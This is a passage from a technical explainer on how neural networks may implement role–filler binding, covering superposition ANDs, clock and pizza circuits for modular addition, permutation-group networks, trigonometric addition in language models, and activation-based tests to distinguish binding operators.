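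To test this, Queiruga fitted networks of 1 to 50 neurons to the function 1/(1 + cos²(πx)) and measured slopes of −2.18 for the plain layer and −3.12 for the GLU. The GLU could reach the same error with 15 neurons as the plain layer with 50. Although a gated neuron has more weights, the GLU needed only about half as many parameters.

The advantage was smaller in higher dimensions. For the product sin(4x)sin(4y), the slopes were −0.91 for plain layers and −1.55 for gated ones. On airfoil measurements they were −0.25 and −0.39, and on California house prices both were −0.09. Queiruga suggests that faster scaling may be one reason gated layers replaced plain ones in language models, but acknowledges that the experiments used shallow networks and that real tasks may not be smooth enough to benefit. The experiments do not show that language models use their gates for binding.

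### Many ANDs with few neurons

For features that are either present (1) or absent (0), multiplication is logical AND, which a single neuron computes as ReLU(x + y − 1). A list of ANDs can represent bindings. If each role and each filler has its own coordinate, the entries of their tensor product are the ANDs of every role with every filler.

Computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons if each AND had its own neuron. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how to use each neuron for many ANDs. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it is active only if at least two features in its subset are present. A linear map then reads the AND of two features by averaging the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both.

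Suppose there are 16,000 neurons and each includes any given feature with probability 0.05. Two features then share about 40 neurons. If only those two features are present, all 40 neurons have the value 1, so their average is 1. If one of the two is present along with one unrelated feature, about two of the 40 neurons also receive the unrelated feature and become active, so the average is 0.05 instead of 0. If one of the two is present along with 20 unrelated features, each of the 40 neurons receives one unrelated feature on average, and the average value is about 1 although the AND is false. The method therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are present at once.

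Hänni and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of active features, the required width grows only as log⁸m/ε², where m is the number of features and ε is the permitted error. If the inputs are in superposition, the width grows roughly as √m/ε². For many successive steps, they add error-correcting layers between them, similar to cleanup in a VSA, and the width then grows roughly as m²ᐟ³.

These formulas describe very large networks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that log⁸m, with logarithms to base two, is about 25 billion for a million features. For 1,000 features it is nearly 100 million, far more than the number of pairs, so the formula implies no saving at that size, even though the example above achieves one. Shi and colleagues also cite *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) for a proof that a network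 able to compute any chosen list of N ANDs needs on the order of N log N bits of parameters, however its neurons share the work.

Even an untrained layer computes ANDs this way. Hänni and colleagues consider a ReLU layer with random, normally distributed weights and no biases. To read the AND of features k and l, they add the outputs of neurons whose weights for k and l have the same sign and subtract the rest. If the weights have variance one and only k and l are present, the same-sign neurons average 0.80 and the others average 0.33. If only one of the two features is present, both groups have the same average and cancel.

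In VSA terms, this readout is an elementwise product. If each feature's code consists of the signs of its weights, one for each neuron, then the readout vector for a pair is the product of the two features' codes, up to a constant. A random ReLU layer thus already contains a noisy elementwise binding of its sparse inputs. With 16,384 neurons and two features present, the typical error for an absent pair is about 0.03. Training would only have to strengthen this binding and produce weights that read it out. Because the binding exists before training, a probe can also find a conjunction that the model never uses.

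Sharing saves neurons because most possible pairs are absent at any moment. An elementwise product of two dense vectors can't save neurons this way because all 1,000 entries matter for every pair of vectors, so the counts in the table still apply. Hänni and colleagues also limit their results to features with two values and note that real networks may use dense or continuous ones.

Whether training finds solutions in which inputs share neurons depends on the task and the loss function. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which a layer of 50 ReLU neurons had to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse inputs. In the first experiment, the network's apparent ability to handle more inputs than it had neurons came from an unintended linear term in the target, and it disappeared when the researchers removed that term in a later experiment. On the corrected task, a network trained with squared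 error computed ReLU for half the inputs and ignored the rest. When the loss was the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, the network spread each input over five to seven neurons and approximated ReLU for all 100.

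## Do networks trained on arithmetic learn a product binding?

Small ReLU networks trained on modular addition learn to store numbers as angles and add the angles, which is phasor binding. Each neuron applies ReLU to a sum, and a product appears only when the next layer adds up many neurons' outputs. Language models also store numbers partly as angles, but how they combine the angles is less certain.

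### Angles on a clock

Addition modulo 12 works like the hours on a clock, so 5 + 9 is 14, which wraps round to 2. If a network stores each number a as an angle of 30a degrees, 5 becomes 150° and 9 becomes 270°. They add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the angle for 2. By adding the angles, the network has multiplied two phasors, which are complex numbers of length one.

With cosines and sines, this takes four products:

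cos 150° cos 270° − sin 150° sin 270° = (−0.87)(0) − (0.5)(−1) = 0.5
sin 150° cos 270° + cos 150° sin 270° = (0.5)(0) + (−0.87)(−1) = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) lies at 60°. The network can find the answer by taking the dot product of this point with each candidate's point, which gives 1 for the candidate 2 and 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3. A second circle, on which each number is 150° further round than the last, helps separate the answer from these neighbours because their dot products there are −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives the right answer a total of 2 and every other candidate at most 1. A number stored on several circles is a phasor vector with one entry per circle.

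An additive code with a linear readout can't solve this task. For numbers a and b, its score for a candidate c would have the form g(a, c) + h(b, c). The correct answer's score, averaged over all pairs of numbers, would then equal the average score of all candidates, so the correct answer couldn't score highest every time. Some component has to compute a term that depends on both numbers.

### A transformer that adds angles

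Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of all pairs. The model had a residual stream of width 128, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons, and it gave its answer at an "=" token after the two numbers. It soon memorised the training pairs but answered new pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

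The trained network placed the numbers on circles and relied on five of them. For each circle, Nanda and colleagues found two directions in the MLP's activations that should carry the cosine and sine of the summed angle. If α and β are the angles of a and b on one circle, the activity along one such direction was approximately

44.6 cos α cos β − 43.6 sin α sin β,

which is close to 44.1 cos(α + β). Across the ten directions, a single cosine or sine of the sum explained between 93% and 98% of the variance. When they removed everything from the neurons' activity except these terms, the loss fell by 77%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised it sharply.

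Attention can do part of the multiplication here, because the "=" token attends almost entirely to the two numbers. The two attention weights therefore sum to about one and depend on the difference between the scores. Suppose a head scores each number by the cosine of its angle and copies the sine. To a first approximation, its output is

½(sin α + sin β) + ¼(cos α − cos β)(sin α − sin β).

Multiplying out the second term gives −¼ sin(α + β) plus terms that depend on only one of the angles. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four heads computed approximately quadratic functions of the sines and cosines. They didn't work out how the ReLU neurons computed the rest.

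The same code appears in other architectures. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a recurrent network whose last layer contains the cosine and sine of the sum, with relative errors below 1%.

### The pizza

Transformers can learn modular addition without learning their attention weights. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. In some of them, they fixed the attention weights so that attention could only average the two numbers' vectors. These networks still learned the task, using a method the researchers call the "pizza", in contrast to the "clock" that Nanda's team had described.

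For 5 and 9 on the 12-hour clock, the average of the two points is (−0.43, −0.25). This lies inside the circle at 210°, halfway between 150° and 270°. Doubling the angle gives 420°, or 60°, which is the right answer. If the average is (x, y), exact doubling would need x² − y² for the cosine and 2xy for the sine. Zhong and colleagues show that absolute values are good enough:

|x| − |y| for the cosine
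(|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 for the sine

The second formula is √2 times the signed minimum of x and y, which ReLU units compute in place of a product. In the example, the formulas give the point (0.18, 0.35), which is at 63°, and the nearest hour is 2. Trained networks use a more complicated version of this circuit.

Unlike the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm can't distinguish sums on a single circle when the numbers being added are opposite each other, because the length of their average, |cos((α − β)/2)|, is then zero. On a 12-hour clock face, 3 + 9 and 4 + 10 have different answers, but both averages lie at the centre. Networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while a clock network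 with three circles got them all right.

As more of the attention was learned rather than fixed, networks switched fairly abruptly from the pizza method to the clock method, and wider networks switched at a higher learned share. But many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles.

### A sum of ReLUs that acts as a product

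Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out what the ReLU neurons in pizza networks do together. Let s be the half-angle (α + β)/2 and γ the angle of a candidate answer. Each neuron has its own preferred angle φ. It computes ReLU(cos(s − φ)), up to a common factor, and contributes to the candidate's score with a weight of cos(γ − 2φ). If the preferred angles are spread evenly round the circle, the sum over neurons approximates the integral

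∫ ReLU(cos(s − φ)) cos(γ − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(α + β − γ).

Cutting off the negative half of a cosine wave creates waves at new frequencies, including one at twice the original. The output weights keep the double-frequency wave and cancel the others. Summing over the neurons approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle.

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the average error of this approximation was between 3% and 5%. They then trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, each neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency, and the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks.

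They also found that a pizza network's outputs fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula (R² of 0.98 against 0.86). The neurons respond weakly to a second wave at twice the main frequency, which strengthens the right answer when the two numbers are nearly opposite. A network's outputs alone therefore don't show which method it uses.

Fixed attention gives both numbers the same preferred angle in each neuron. If the network has separate weights for a and b, each neuron can have two unrelated angles. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if these angles are random and each neuron's output angle is the sum of its two input angles, the probability of a correct answer tends to one as the layer gets wider. The average contribution per neuron is 4/(3π²) cos(α + β − γ), or about 0.14 times the clock's score, and it doesn't depend on the difference between the numbers. A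 plain ReLU layer can therefore produce the clock's output without attention.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm. In both, a typical neuron applies ReLU to the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also finds such neurons in networks with learned attention. If this account is right, ReLU does most of the multiplying even in clock networks, but the account fits less well with the quadratic attention heads that Nanda and colleagues found.

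In this account, each neuron is active only for sums in certain regions of its circle, and the network finds the answer where the regions for several frequencies overlap. The number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus. For a modulus of 113, the formula of McCracken and colleagues implies that six random frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer's score exceeds every other score by at least a fifth of the correct answer's score. The account assumes that each neuron learns a single frequency, but *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained alone may not.

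### Permutations: matrices or cosets?

Numbers under modular addition form a group, a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements, an identity element and an inverse for every element. A representation of a group assigns each element a matrix, so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations. Chughtai and colleagues tested whether networks learn such matrices for other groups, especially the group of 120 permutations of five objects. This group's representations include the "standard" representation, which uses four-by-four matrices, and the "sign" representation, which assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest.

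Chughtai and colleagues trained a network with 128 ReLU neurons to combine two permutations, a and b. Two matrix representations of the permutations accounted for nearly all of the network's embeddings and for 85% of the variance of its outputs. A linear map could recover the matrix of the combined permutation ab from the neurons almost exactly, and removing that information destroyed the network's performance. The researchers concluded that the ReLU layer multiplies the matrices of a and b, which would be a matrix binding with both factors taken from the input.

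Some of their own results fit this account poorly. In the neurons devoted to the standard representation, the matrix of ab explained 11% of the variance, while the separate matrices of a and b explained 77%. Multiplying two four-by-four matrices also takes 64 products, which at four ReLU neurons each would need 256 neurons, twice as many as the network had.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and came to a different conclusion. Suppose a and b are permutations of five objects, and ab means b followed by a. Then ab moves object 1 to place 5 exactly when b moves object 1 to some intermediate place and a moves the object there to place 5. A neuron can test this by assigning a different number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, to each intermediate place and subtracting the number for b's place from the number for a's. The difference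 is zero only if the places agree. Since ReLU sets negative differences to zero, a second neuron has to subtract in the opposite order. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of object and place, identify any permutation.

A neuron of this kind gives the same response to all permutations in a coset, which is a set of permutations that share an intermediate place. In 228 networks, over 99% of the neurons varied less within cosets than chance would predict, and most hardly varied at all. When Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which combines both directions of the subtraction, the loss fell almost to zero. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign, where the matrices are single numbers and two neurons can compute the product exactly.

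Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) partly reconciled the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found that each neuron belongs to a single matrix representation and is also constant on cosets. For the standard representation, the weights are built from five vectors that every permutation only reorders, and the circuit needs one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, or 25 in all. Another four-by-four representation needs ten vectors and therefore 100 neurons. This explains why networks learn it less often, although multiplying its matrices would take just as many products. The circuit's score for a candidate c depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity when c is the right answer. Here again, a sum of ReLUs replaces the matrix product, so the network doesn't compute the product's entries one by one.

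Wu and colleagues tested each explanation by turning it into a proof of a network's accuracy that was faster than checking every input. Proofs based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, while those based on the coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network. Their explanation also failed for about half of the networks, often because the weights did not follow the predicted pattern. They repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the coset explanation cannot describe and got similar results, so those interventions are weak evidence for the coset explanation.

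### Helices in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which learned arithmetic from general text. They describe the vector for a number as a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 37 + 48, the circle of period 10 can give the last digit, 5, and the circle of period 100 only has to place the sum near 85.

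To test whether GPT-J uses this code, the model was given a sum with the wrong first number, and that number's vector was replaced with the fitted helix for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when the right number's actual vector was used. A general-purpose linear compression raised it by 6.13 and a polynomial by 3.09. The helix did worse than the compression on some other tasks, such as integer division by 5, so it is probably not the whole representation.

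In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy both helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the middle MLPs use the clock's trigonometric products, but they could not isolate this computation. Some of the evidence would also fit an additive mechanism, because adding two positions on the linear part of the helix gives the position of the sum without any product. Their preliminary results suggest that this linear part is too noisy in GPT-J for accurate addition on its own. In Llama, the helix for the sum had a weaker effect on the answer, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama's gated MLPs can multiply directly.

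Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had proposed a rival account, in which the same three models rely on many neurons that each apply a simple heuristic, rather than on one algorithm. The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron whose input repeats each time the sum rises by 10 is active only for certain last digits, and that could equally be called a heuristic. The accounts differ on whether the model first builds a code for the sum and then reads the answer from it. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines the heuristic neurons across symbols, text and code, and *Beyond the Readout* (2026) examines a number code shared across modalities and operations.

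### What carries over to binding

The small networks show that gradient descent can find a product-like operation in a plain ReLU layer. However, Nanda's network was trained on the same 3,800 or so pairs thousands of times, and such networks failed to generalise without weight decay or some other regularisation. It also used about 100 neurons for each complex product, while a bilinear layer needs four. At that rate, binding two vectors of 500 complex numbers would take about 50,000 neurons, roughly three times the width of a 16,384-neuron layer. But the network had neurons to spare, so the number it used is weak evidence of the minimum it needed.

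Modular addition also favours phasor binding in a way that most text does not. The sum of two numbers is another number from the same list, and multiplying their phasors gives exactly the phasor of that sum. A model that reads "the box is red" doesn't have to produce a particular result like this, so it can use any code from which it can later recover "red". Even within arithmetic, researchers have mostly analysed operations that can be undone. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) studies multiplication modulo composite numbers, which cannot always be undone. For example, 2 × 3 and 2 × 9 are both 6 modulo 12.

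The operands are also few. A network that adds modulo 113 is trained on every number and can learn a suitable position for each one on each circle. A language model has to bind names and descriptions that may not have appeared in its training, and their vectors also have to serve many other purposes.

Above all, these networks never store several pairs in one vector, so they never have to unbind one pair from a sum. Their codes would do this poorly. With five frequencies, the correct match scores 1, and each unrelated pair in the sum adds noise of about 0.32. Even with only two pairs in the sum, unbinding one and comparing the result with all 113 numbers would often return the wrong number. The pizza algorithm would do worse still, because the strength of its output depends on the difference between the two numbers, and a pair of nearly opposite numbers would add almost nothing to the sum.

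## How can one test which binding operator a model uses?

Researchers could trace the operator through the weights of small arithmetic networks, but in a language model they usually have to work from activations. One way is to put the same fillers into the same roles in many prompts, for example Ann and Bob as the owner and the tenant of a house, and record the activations at one token and layer. Let h(r, f) be the average activation over all prompts in which filler f has role r. The operators differ in how h changes with the role when the filler is fixed.

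### Moving a filler to another role

Binding operators differ in how the difference between two roles, h(r₁, f) − h(r₂, f), depends on the filler f. Under an additive code, the difference is r₁ − r₂ for every filler, so a vector that changes Ann from tenant to owner does the same for Bob. Under matrix binding, it is (M₁ − M₂)f, a fixed linear function of the filler. Under an elementwise product, it is (r₁ − r₂) ⊙ f, so the entries where the two roles agree stay the same, and the others change in proportion to the filler's entries.

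Researchers don't observe f itself, but they can compare the two activations with each other:

| Operator | Change when role 1 replaces role 2 | How to get h(r₁, f) from h(r₂, f) |
|---|---|---|
| Additive code | r₁ − r₂ | Add r₁ − r₂ |
| Matrix binding | (M₁ − M₂)f | Multiply by M₁M₂⁻¹ |
| Elementwise product | (r₁ − r₂) ⊙ f | Multiply each entry by a fixed ratio |
| Circular convolution | (r₁ − r₂) ⊛ f | Multiply each Fourier coefficient by a fixed ratio |
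| Phasor binding | (r₁ − r₂) ⊙ f, with complex entries | Turn each entry by a fixed angle |
| Tensor product | (r₁ − r₂)fᵀ | Multiply by any matrix that sends r₂ to r₁ |

The table assumes that researchers know the basis in which the network multiplies. If the network applies an unknown invertible matrix C to the elementwise product, the map between two roles becomes CDC⁻¹, where D is diagonal. Almost every matrix has this form if D may be complex, so a single map is weak evidence. With three roles, researchers can compare two maps, one from role 3 to role 1 and one from role 3 to role 2. Under an elementwise product, these maps share their eigenvectors, so applying them in either order gives the same result, which is not true of two unrelated matrices.

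Convolution, phasor binding and the powers of one permutation also pass this test, because all are elementwise products in some basis. The eigenvalues narrow the choice a little, since they are real for an elementwise product of real vectors and complex numbers of magnitude one for phasors and permutations.

These tests require many fillers, because a linear map on vectors of length 4,096 can fit any 4,096 linearly independent fillers exactly. Researchers need either more fillers than dimensions or a small subspace, and they have to test the map on held-out fillers.

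### The interaction test

A simpler test only asks whether the code is additive. It splits each activation into four parts:

h(r, f) = overall average + role part + filler part + interaction.

The role part is the role's average minus the overall average, and the filler part is the same for the filler. The interaction is whatever remains. Suppose a network uses the elementwise product with owner = (1, 2), tenant = (3, 1), Ann = (2, 1) and Bob = (4, 3):

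| | Ann | Bob | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | (2, 2) | (4, 6) | (3, 4) |
| Tenant | (6, 1) | (12, 3) | (9, 2) |
| Average | (4, 1.5) | (8, 4.5) | (6, 3) |

Without an interaction, the vector for Ann as owner would be (3, 4) + (4, 1.5) − (6, 3) = (1, 2.5). The actual vector is (2, 2), so the interaction is (1, −0.5). This equals ¼(owner − tenant) ⊙ (Ann − Bob), and under matrix binding the interaction would be ¼(M₁ − M₂)(f₁ − f₂). The other three cells have the same interaction or its negative. If the network had added the vectors instead, the cells would be (3, 3), (5, 5), (5, 2) and (7, 4), and the interaction would be zero.

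In this example, the interaction makes up only 7% of the variance. An additive model would explain the other 93%, even though the network computes only products. The interaction is small because all the entries are positive, which makes the averages large. With ten random roles and ten random fillers whose entries average zero, the interaction would make up about 82%. So a small interaction doesn't mean that binding is unimportant, provided the interaction exceeds the noise between prompts.

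A two-by-two table of roles and fillers can't show which operator produced the interaction, because any of the bilinear operators could produce any vector there. A larger table can help tell them apart. Under an elementwise product, each coordinate of the interaction is a number for the role times a number for the filler, so its values across the table form a matrix of rank one. Matrix binding allows a higher rank, which can appear when there are at least three roles and three fillers.

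Normalisation can also create an interaction from a purely additive code, because it divides r + f by a length that depends on both vectors. If an interaction appears after normalisation, one therefore needs to check whether it is also present in the residual stream before normalisation.

### Why tensor-product models fit so easily

Another approach is to fit a tensor-product model to the activations and see how well it does. For a single pair, this is no test at all. If the role vectors are linearly independent and so are the filler vectors, then the tensor products of all pairs are linearly independent too. A linear map W can send linearly independent vectors to any targets whatever. So for any function g of role and filler, some W satisfies

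W(r ⊗ f) = g(r, f)

for every pair. The network could add the vectors, multiply them or look up a random vector for each pair, and the fit would be perfect.

Sums of pairs do constrain the model, because the network's vector must then equal g(r₁, f₁) + g(r₂, f₂) + …, with no term that depends on two pairs at once. This tests superposition but leaves g free. To constrain g, researchers can shorten the role and filler codes until they are no longer independent, or leave some pairs out of the data and predict them. Doing both helps, because if the codes are long enough for all pairs to be independent, the other pairs don't determine what W does to a missing one.

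### Tensor product decomposition

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues introduced this kind of fitting for trained networks in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018). They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, on lists of up to six digits. An encoder compressed each list into 60 numbers, and a decoder used those numbers to output the list in its original, reversed or sorted order. They then fitted W(Σ r ⊗ f) to the encoder's vectors, learning W and all the role and filler codes, and passed the fitted vectors to the unchanged decoder. Substitution accuracy is the share of lists that the decoder still got right.

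The method is good at identifying which roles a network distinguishes. For a network that reversed lists, roles that counted from the end gave 99%, while roles that counted from the start gave 6%. For a network that sorted lists, giving every digit the same role still gave 89%, since sorting doesn't depend on position. Four sentence encoders of the time also looked much like unordered collections of words, and structured roles gave only modest gains.

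It is much less informative about the operator. Ten digits in six positions make 60 pairs, and the codes had 20 entries each, so W could give every pair its own arbitrary vector. In an appendix, McCoy and colleagues tried other operators on the reversing network, with roles counted from the end:

| Operator in the fitted model | Codes of length 20 | Codes of length 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | 99.3% | 98.8% |
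| Elementwise product | 61.7% | 99.2% |
| Circular convolution | 4.5% | 96.4% |

At length 60, the bound vectors of the 60 pairs are linearly independent for almost any choice of codes, whichever operator produced them, so W can again map them to any outputs. At length 20, the elementwise product and convolution allow at most 20 independent vectors. The table therefore mostly reflects the size of the fitted model. A bad fit can also mislead, because it can result from failed training. Roles that count from both ends include counting from the end as a special case, yet convolution scored only 6.6% with them, so training must have failed there.

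Two other checks in the appendix are more useful. The tensor product of a ten-entry filler and a six-entry role has 60 entries, as many as the encoder's vector. A model using this product scored 99% with W and almost zero without it. The network therefore did not store a tensor product in its own coordinates. Its code was at best a linear transformation of a tensor product, which is also true of the output of every bilinear operator.

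The second check shortened the role codes, and accuracy fell from 99% with six entries to 67% with five and 14% with three. A role code with n entries makes each role's matrix a weighted sum of n shared matrices, so this network needed six independent matrices for its six positions. Unrelated role matrices would be independent in this way, but so would the matrices for elementwise products with independent roles.

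In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) let the fitted model learn the roles as well. They applied this method to a recurrent network that translates commands such as "jump left twice" into sequences of actions. Learned roles gave a substitution accuracy of 94.8%, compared with 44% for the best hand-made scheme. A learned role can depend on the whole command, and one appeared only in commands containing "after". Learning the roles makes the method more widely applicable but also gives the fitted model more freedom.

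McCoy (2025), in *Bridging the Divide Between Linguistics and NLP*, reports close fits for small transformers too. These transformers copy or reverse lists of numbers, and McCoy concludes that such networks have implicit symbolic structure. The fits support describing the network's representation as a sum with one term for each number and its position, but they don't show how the network computes each term.

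*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* extends the method to large language models, using sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. At the full stop, the fitted model explained over 60% of the variance in Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, and over 90% in three sentence-embedding models. This is evidence for superposition, because only 159 pair vectors account for more than 29,000 possible sentences. Linear probes could also distinguish subjects from objects, which would be impossible with a purely additive code.

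The same work derives several known regularities from tensor products, but most of them need only the sum. One is the analogy

⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ ≈ ⟨2 5 7⟩,

where each bracket stands for the network's vector for that list. It replaces 1 with 5 in second position, and everything else cancels. It would hold just as well if the network had an unrelated random vector for each digit in each position. An analogy that tested the operator would have to compare replacing 1 with 5 in second position and in third.

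The results from activation patching, which copies an activation from one prompt into another and measures the effect on the answer, have the same gap. Patches built from the fitted model had almost exactly the same effects as ordinary ones, with correlations above 0.999. But each patch exchanged one subject for another, so the role never changed. The codes had 128 entries for 82 words and four entries for three roles, which again left the pair vectors unconstrained.

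An exploratory experiment in the paper gives more direct evidence about the operator. It left some filler–role pairs out of the training data, and the fit generalised to them, which would not be possible if each pair had an arbitrary vector. To tell matrix binding from an elementwise product, one would have to fit both to the same data, with codes of several lengths, and compare their predictions for the omitted pairs.

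### Sums of tokens in GPT-2

In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) looked for VSA operations in the weights of GPT-2 small. They multiplied several of its matrices by their own transposes and found large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so the vectors that make up these matrices are nearly orthogonal. Matrix binding works well with such matrices. But randomly initialized matrices have the same property before training, and so does the identity matrix, which copies a vector without marking its role.

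In their second experiment, they tried to reconstruct the input weights of MLP neurons as unweighted sums of token embeddings. For over 80% of first-layer neurons, the best sum they found had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the neuron's weights, although this figure includes sums that also contain output vectors of attention heads. Some of these sums are easy to interpret. One consists largely of male first names, and another contains "remarked", "commented", "complained" and "said".

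A similarity of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the squared length of the weights, and a search over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens might reach it by chance. If the 768-entry token embeddings were independent random directions, the 20 closest to any given direction would each have a similarity of about 0.13 with it, and their sum would have a similarity of about 0.5. The real baseline may be lower, because GPT-2's embeddings are not independent and Knittel and colleagues restricted which tokens could enter a sum. Running the same search on random target vectors would measure this baseline. The related meanings within a sum are better evidence, although words with related meanings also have similar embeddings and so tend to enter a sum together.

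Even if a neuron's weights perfectly matched a sum of name embeddings, this would show superposition and not binding, because the neuron would respond to any of those names, whatever their role. Evidence of binding would require matching neurons to sums of the form Mv₁ + Mv₂ + …, where the same M marks the same role for many neurons.

In a further experiment, Knittel and colleagues chose from token embeddings and the output vectors of attention heads and MLP neurons. In the middle layers, 30% to 50% of neurons reached a similarity of 0.3. One second-layer neuron matched the absence of two first-layer neurons with a similarity of 0.91. These matches show which components read the output of which others. Knittel and colleagues count them as binding because they use the word for multiplication by any suitable matrix. They call their findings preliminary.

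### The Hyperdimensional Probe

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, translate activations into a VSA code. Their prompts are analogies such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso", without the last word. They assign a random vector of 4,096 entries of ±1 to each of 2,996 concepts, and represent the complete analogy by the signs of

denmark ⊙ krone + mexico ⊙ peso.

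An MLP with 55 to 71 million parameters is then trained to produce this code from the language model's activations at the last token of the prompt. Multiplying the MLP's output by the vector for Mexico should give the vector for peso, plus noise.

For six language models, the probe's output had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with the intended code, compared with 0.5 for scrambled activations. A constant output would also score 0.5 if the sign step turns zeros into −1, because three quarters of the code's entries are then −1. Unbinding returned the right word in 83% of cases, while the language models' own first prediction was right in 35%.

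Bronzini and colleagues drew the probe's vectors at random and chose the elementwise product to bind them, and the language models never encountered either. For the probe to succeed, the activations only have to contain enough information for its MLP to work out which words to combine. A list of words would be enough, or just Mexico and the fact that the topic is currencies. An MLP of this size could probably also learn to output the convolution of the same vectors, or an unrelated random vector for each pair, and its success would then seem to support a different operator.

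Some of the answers may also come from the probe itself. The test prompts used a new wording, "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to", but the same word pairs as the training prompts. The MLP could therefore have learned that Mexico goes with peso, which might explain part of its lead over the language models. In control tests, accuracy fell to 8% with scrambled activations and 10% with unrelated concepts. These results show that the probe depends on its input, but not that the input contains bound pairs. For mathematical analogies, the probe found no concepts in 89.5% of cases. The cause could be the language models, as Bronzini and colleagues suggest, or the probe's training set, in which less than 2% of the examples were mathematical.

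Bronzini and colleagues note that a translation in one direction can't establish what the model uses. In preliminary tests with a translation in both directions, they changed the language of a model's output by replacing, for example, a vector for French with one for Spanish. Each vector stood for a single concept, so the tests did not involve binding.

### Dhayalkar's measures

Dhayalkar proposes three ways to measure how closely a transformer resembles a VSA. The first is recoverability. Researchers insert known roles and fillers, through prompts or by editing the residual stream, and test whether a probe can recover a filler from its role. If they insert only one role-filler pair, an additive code also passes this test.

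The second is interference, measured by repeating the test with more pairs and with more similar ones. An additive code fails as soon as there are two pairs. The resulting curves would hardly distinguish convolution from the elementwise product, though, because Hiratani and Sompolinsky's formulas give them similar errors when there are many pairs.

The third measure fits known operators, such as a convolution or a fixed permutation, to what a head does. A head can match these operators only up to its rank, and only when the role is fixed in its weights. Researchers would have to apply this measure to MLP layers to look for operators that multiply two activations.

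Dhayalkar also suggests comparing the similarities between activations with those in an artificial VSA code. If roles are orthogonal to fillers, the dot product of two additive codes is r·r′ + f·f′, so two pairs with the same filler are similar even if their roles are orthogonal. For tensor products, the dot product is (r·r′)(f·f′), which is zero if the roles are orthogonal. Elementwise products of random vectors approximate the same formula up to a constant factor. One can therefore use this comparison to distinguish sums from products, but not easily to distinguish between types of product.

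### Why interventions are needed

All these measurements show what information is present in the activations, but Soulos and colleagues point out that models sometimes fail at a task even when a classifier can extract the information they need. They therefore edited the encoder's vector. For "jump opposite left", they subtracted the fitted vector for "opposite" in its role and added the one for "around". The decoder then produced the actions for "jump around left", and several edits in a row also worked with high accuracy. This shows that the decoder uses the pair vectors. But the edit replaces one filler with another in the same role, so, like the patches above, it would work whatever vector represented each pair.

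To test the operator, researchers have to intervene by moving a filler into a role that was withheld for that filler during fitting. Suppose the fitting data include many names as both owner and tenant, but Bob only as tenant. The researchers can predict the vector for Bob as owner from his tenant vector by adding the average difference between owners and tenants, multiplying each entry by a fitted ratio, or applying a fitted matrix. They then replace the original activation with each prediction and ask the model who owns the house. For comparison, they also insert the activation from a prompt in which Bob is the owner, which gives the best result to expect, and try a random change of the same size, which shows how much an arbitrary disturbance affects the answer. If adding the average difference works as well as inserting the real activation for every name, there is no reason to assume a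 more complicated operator at that point in the network.

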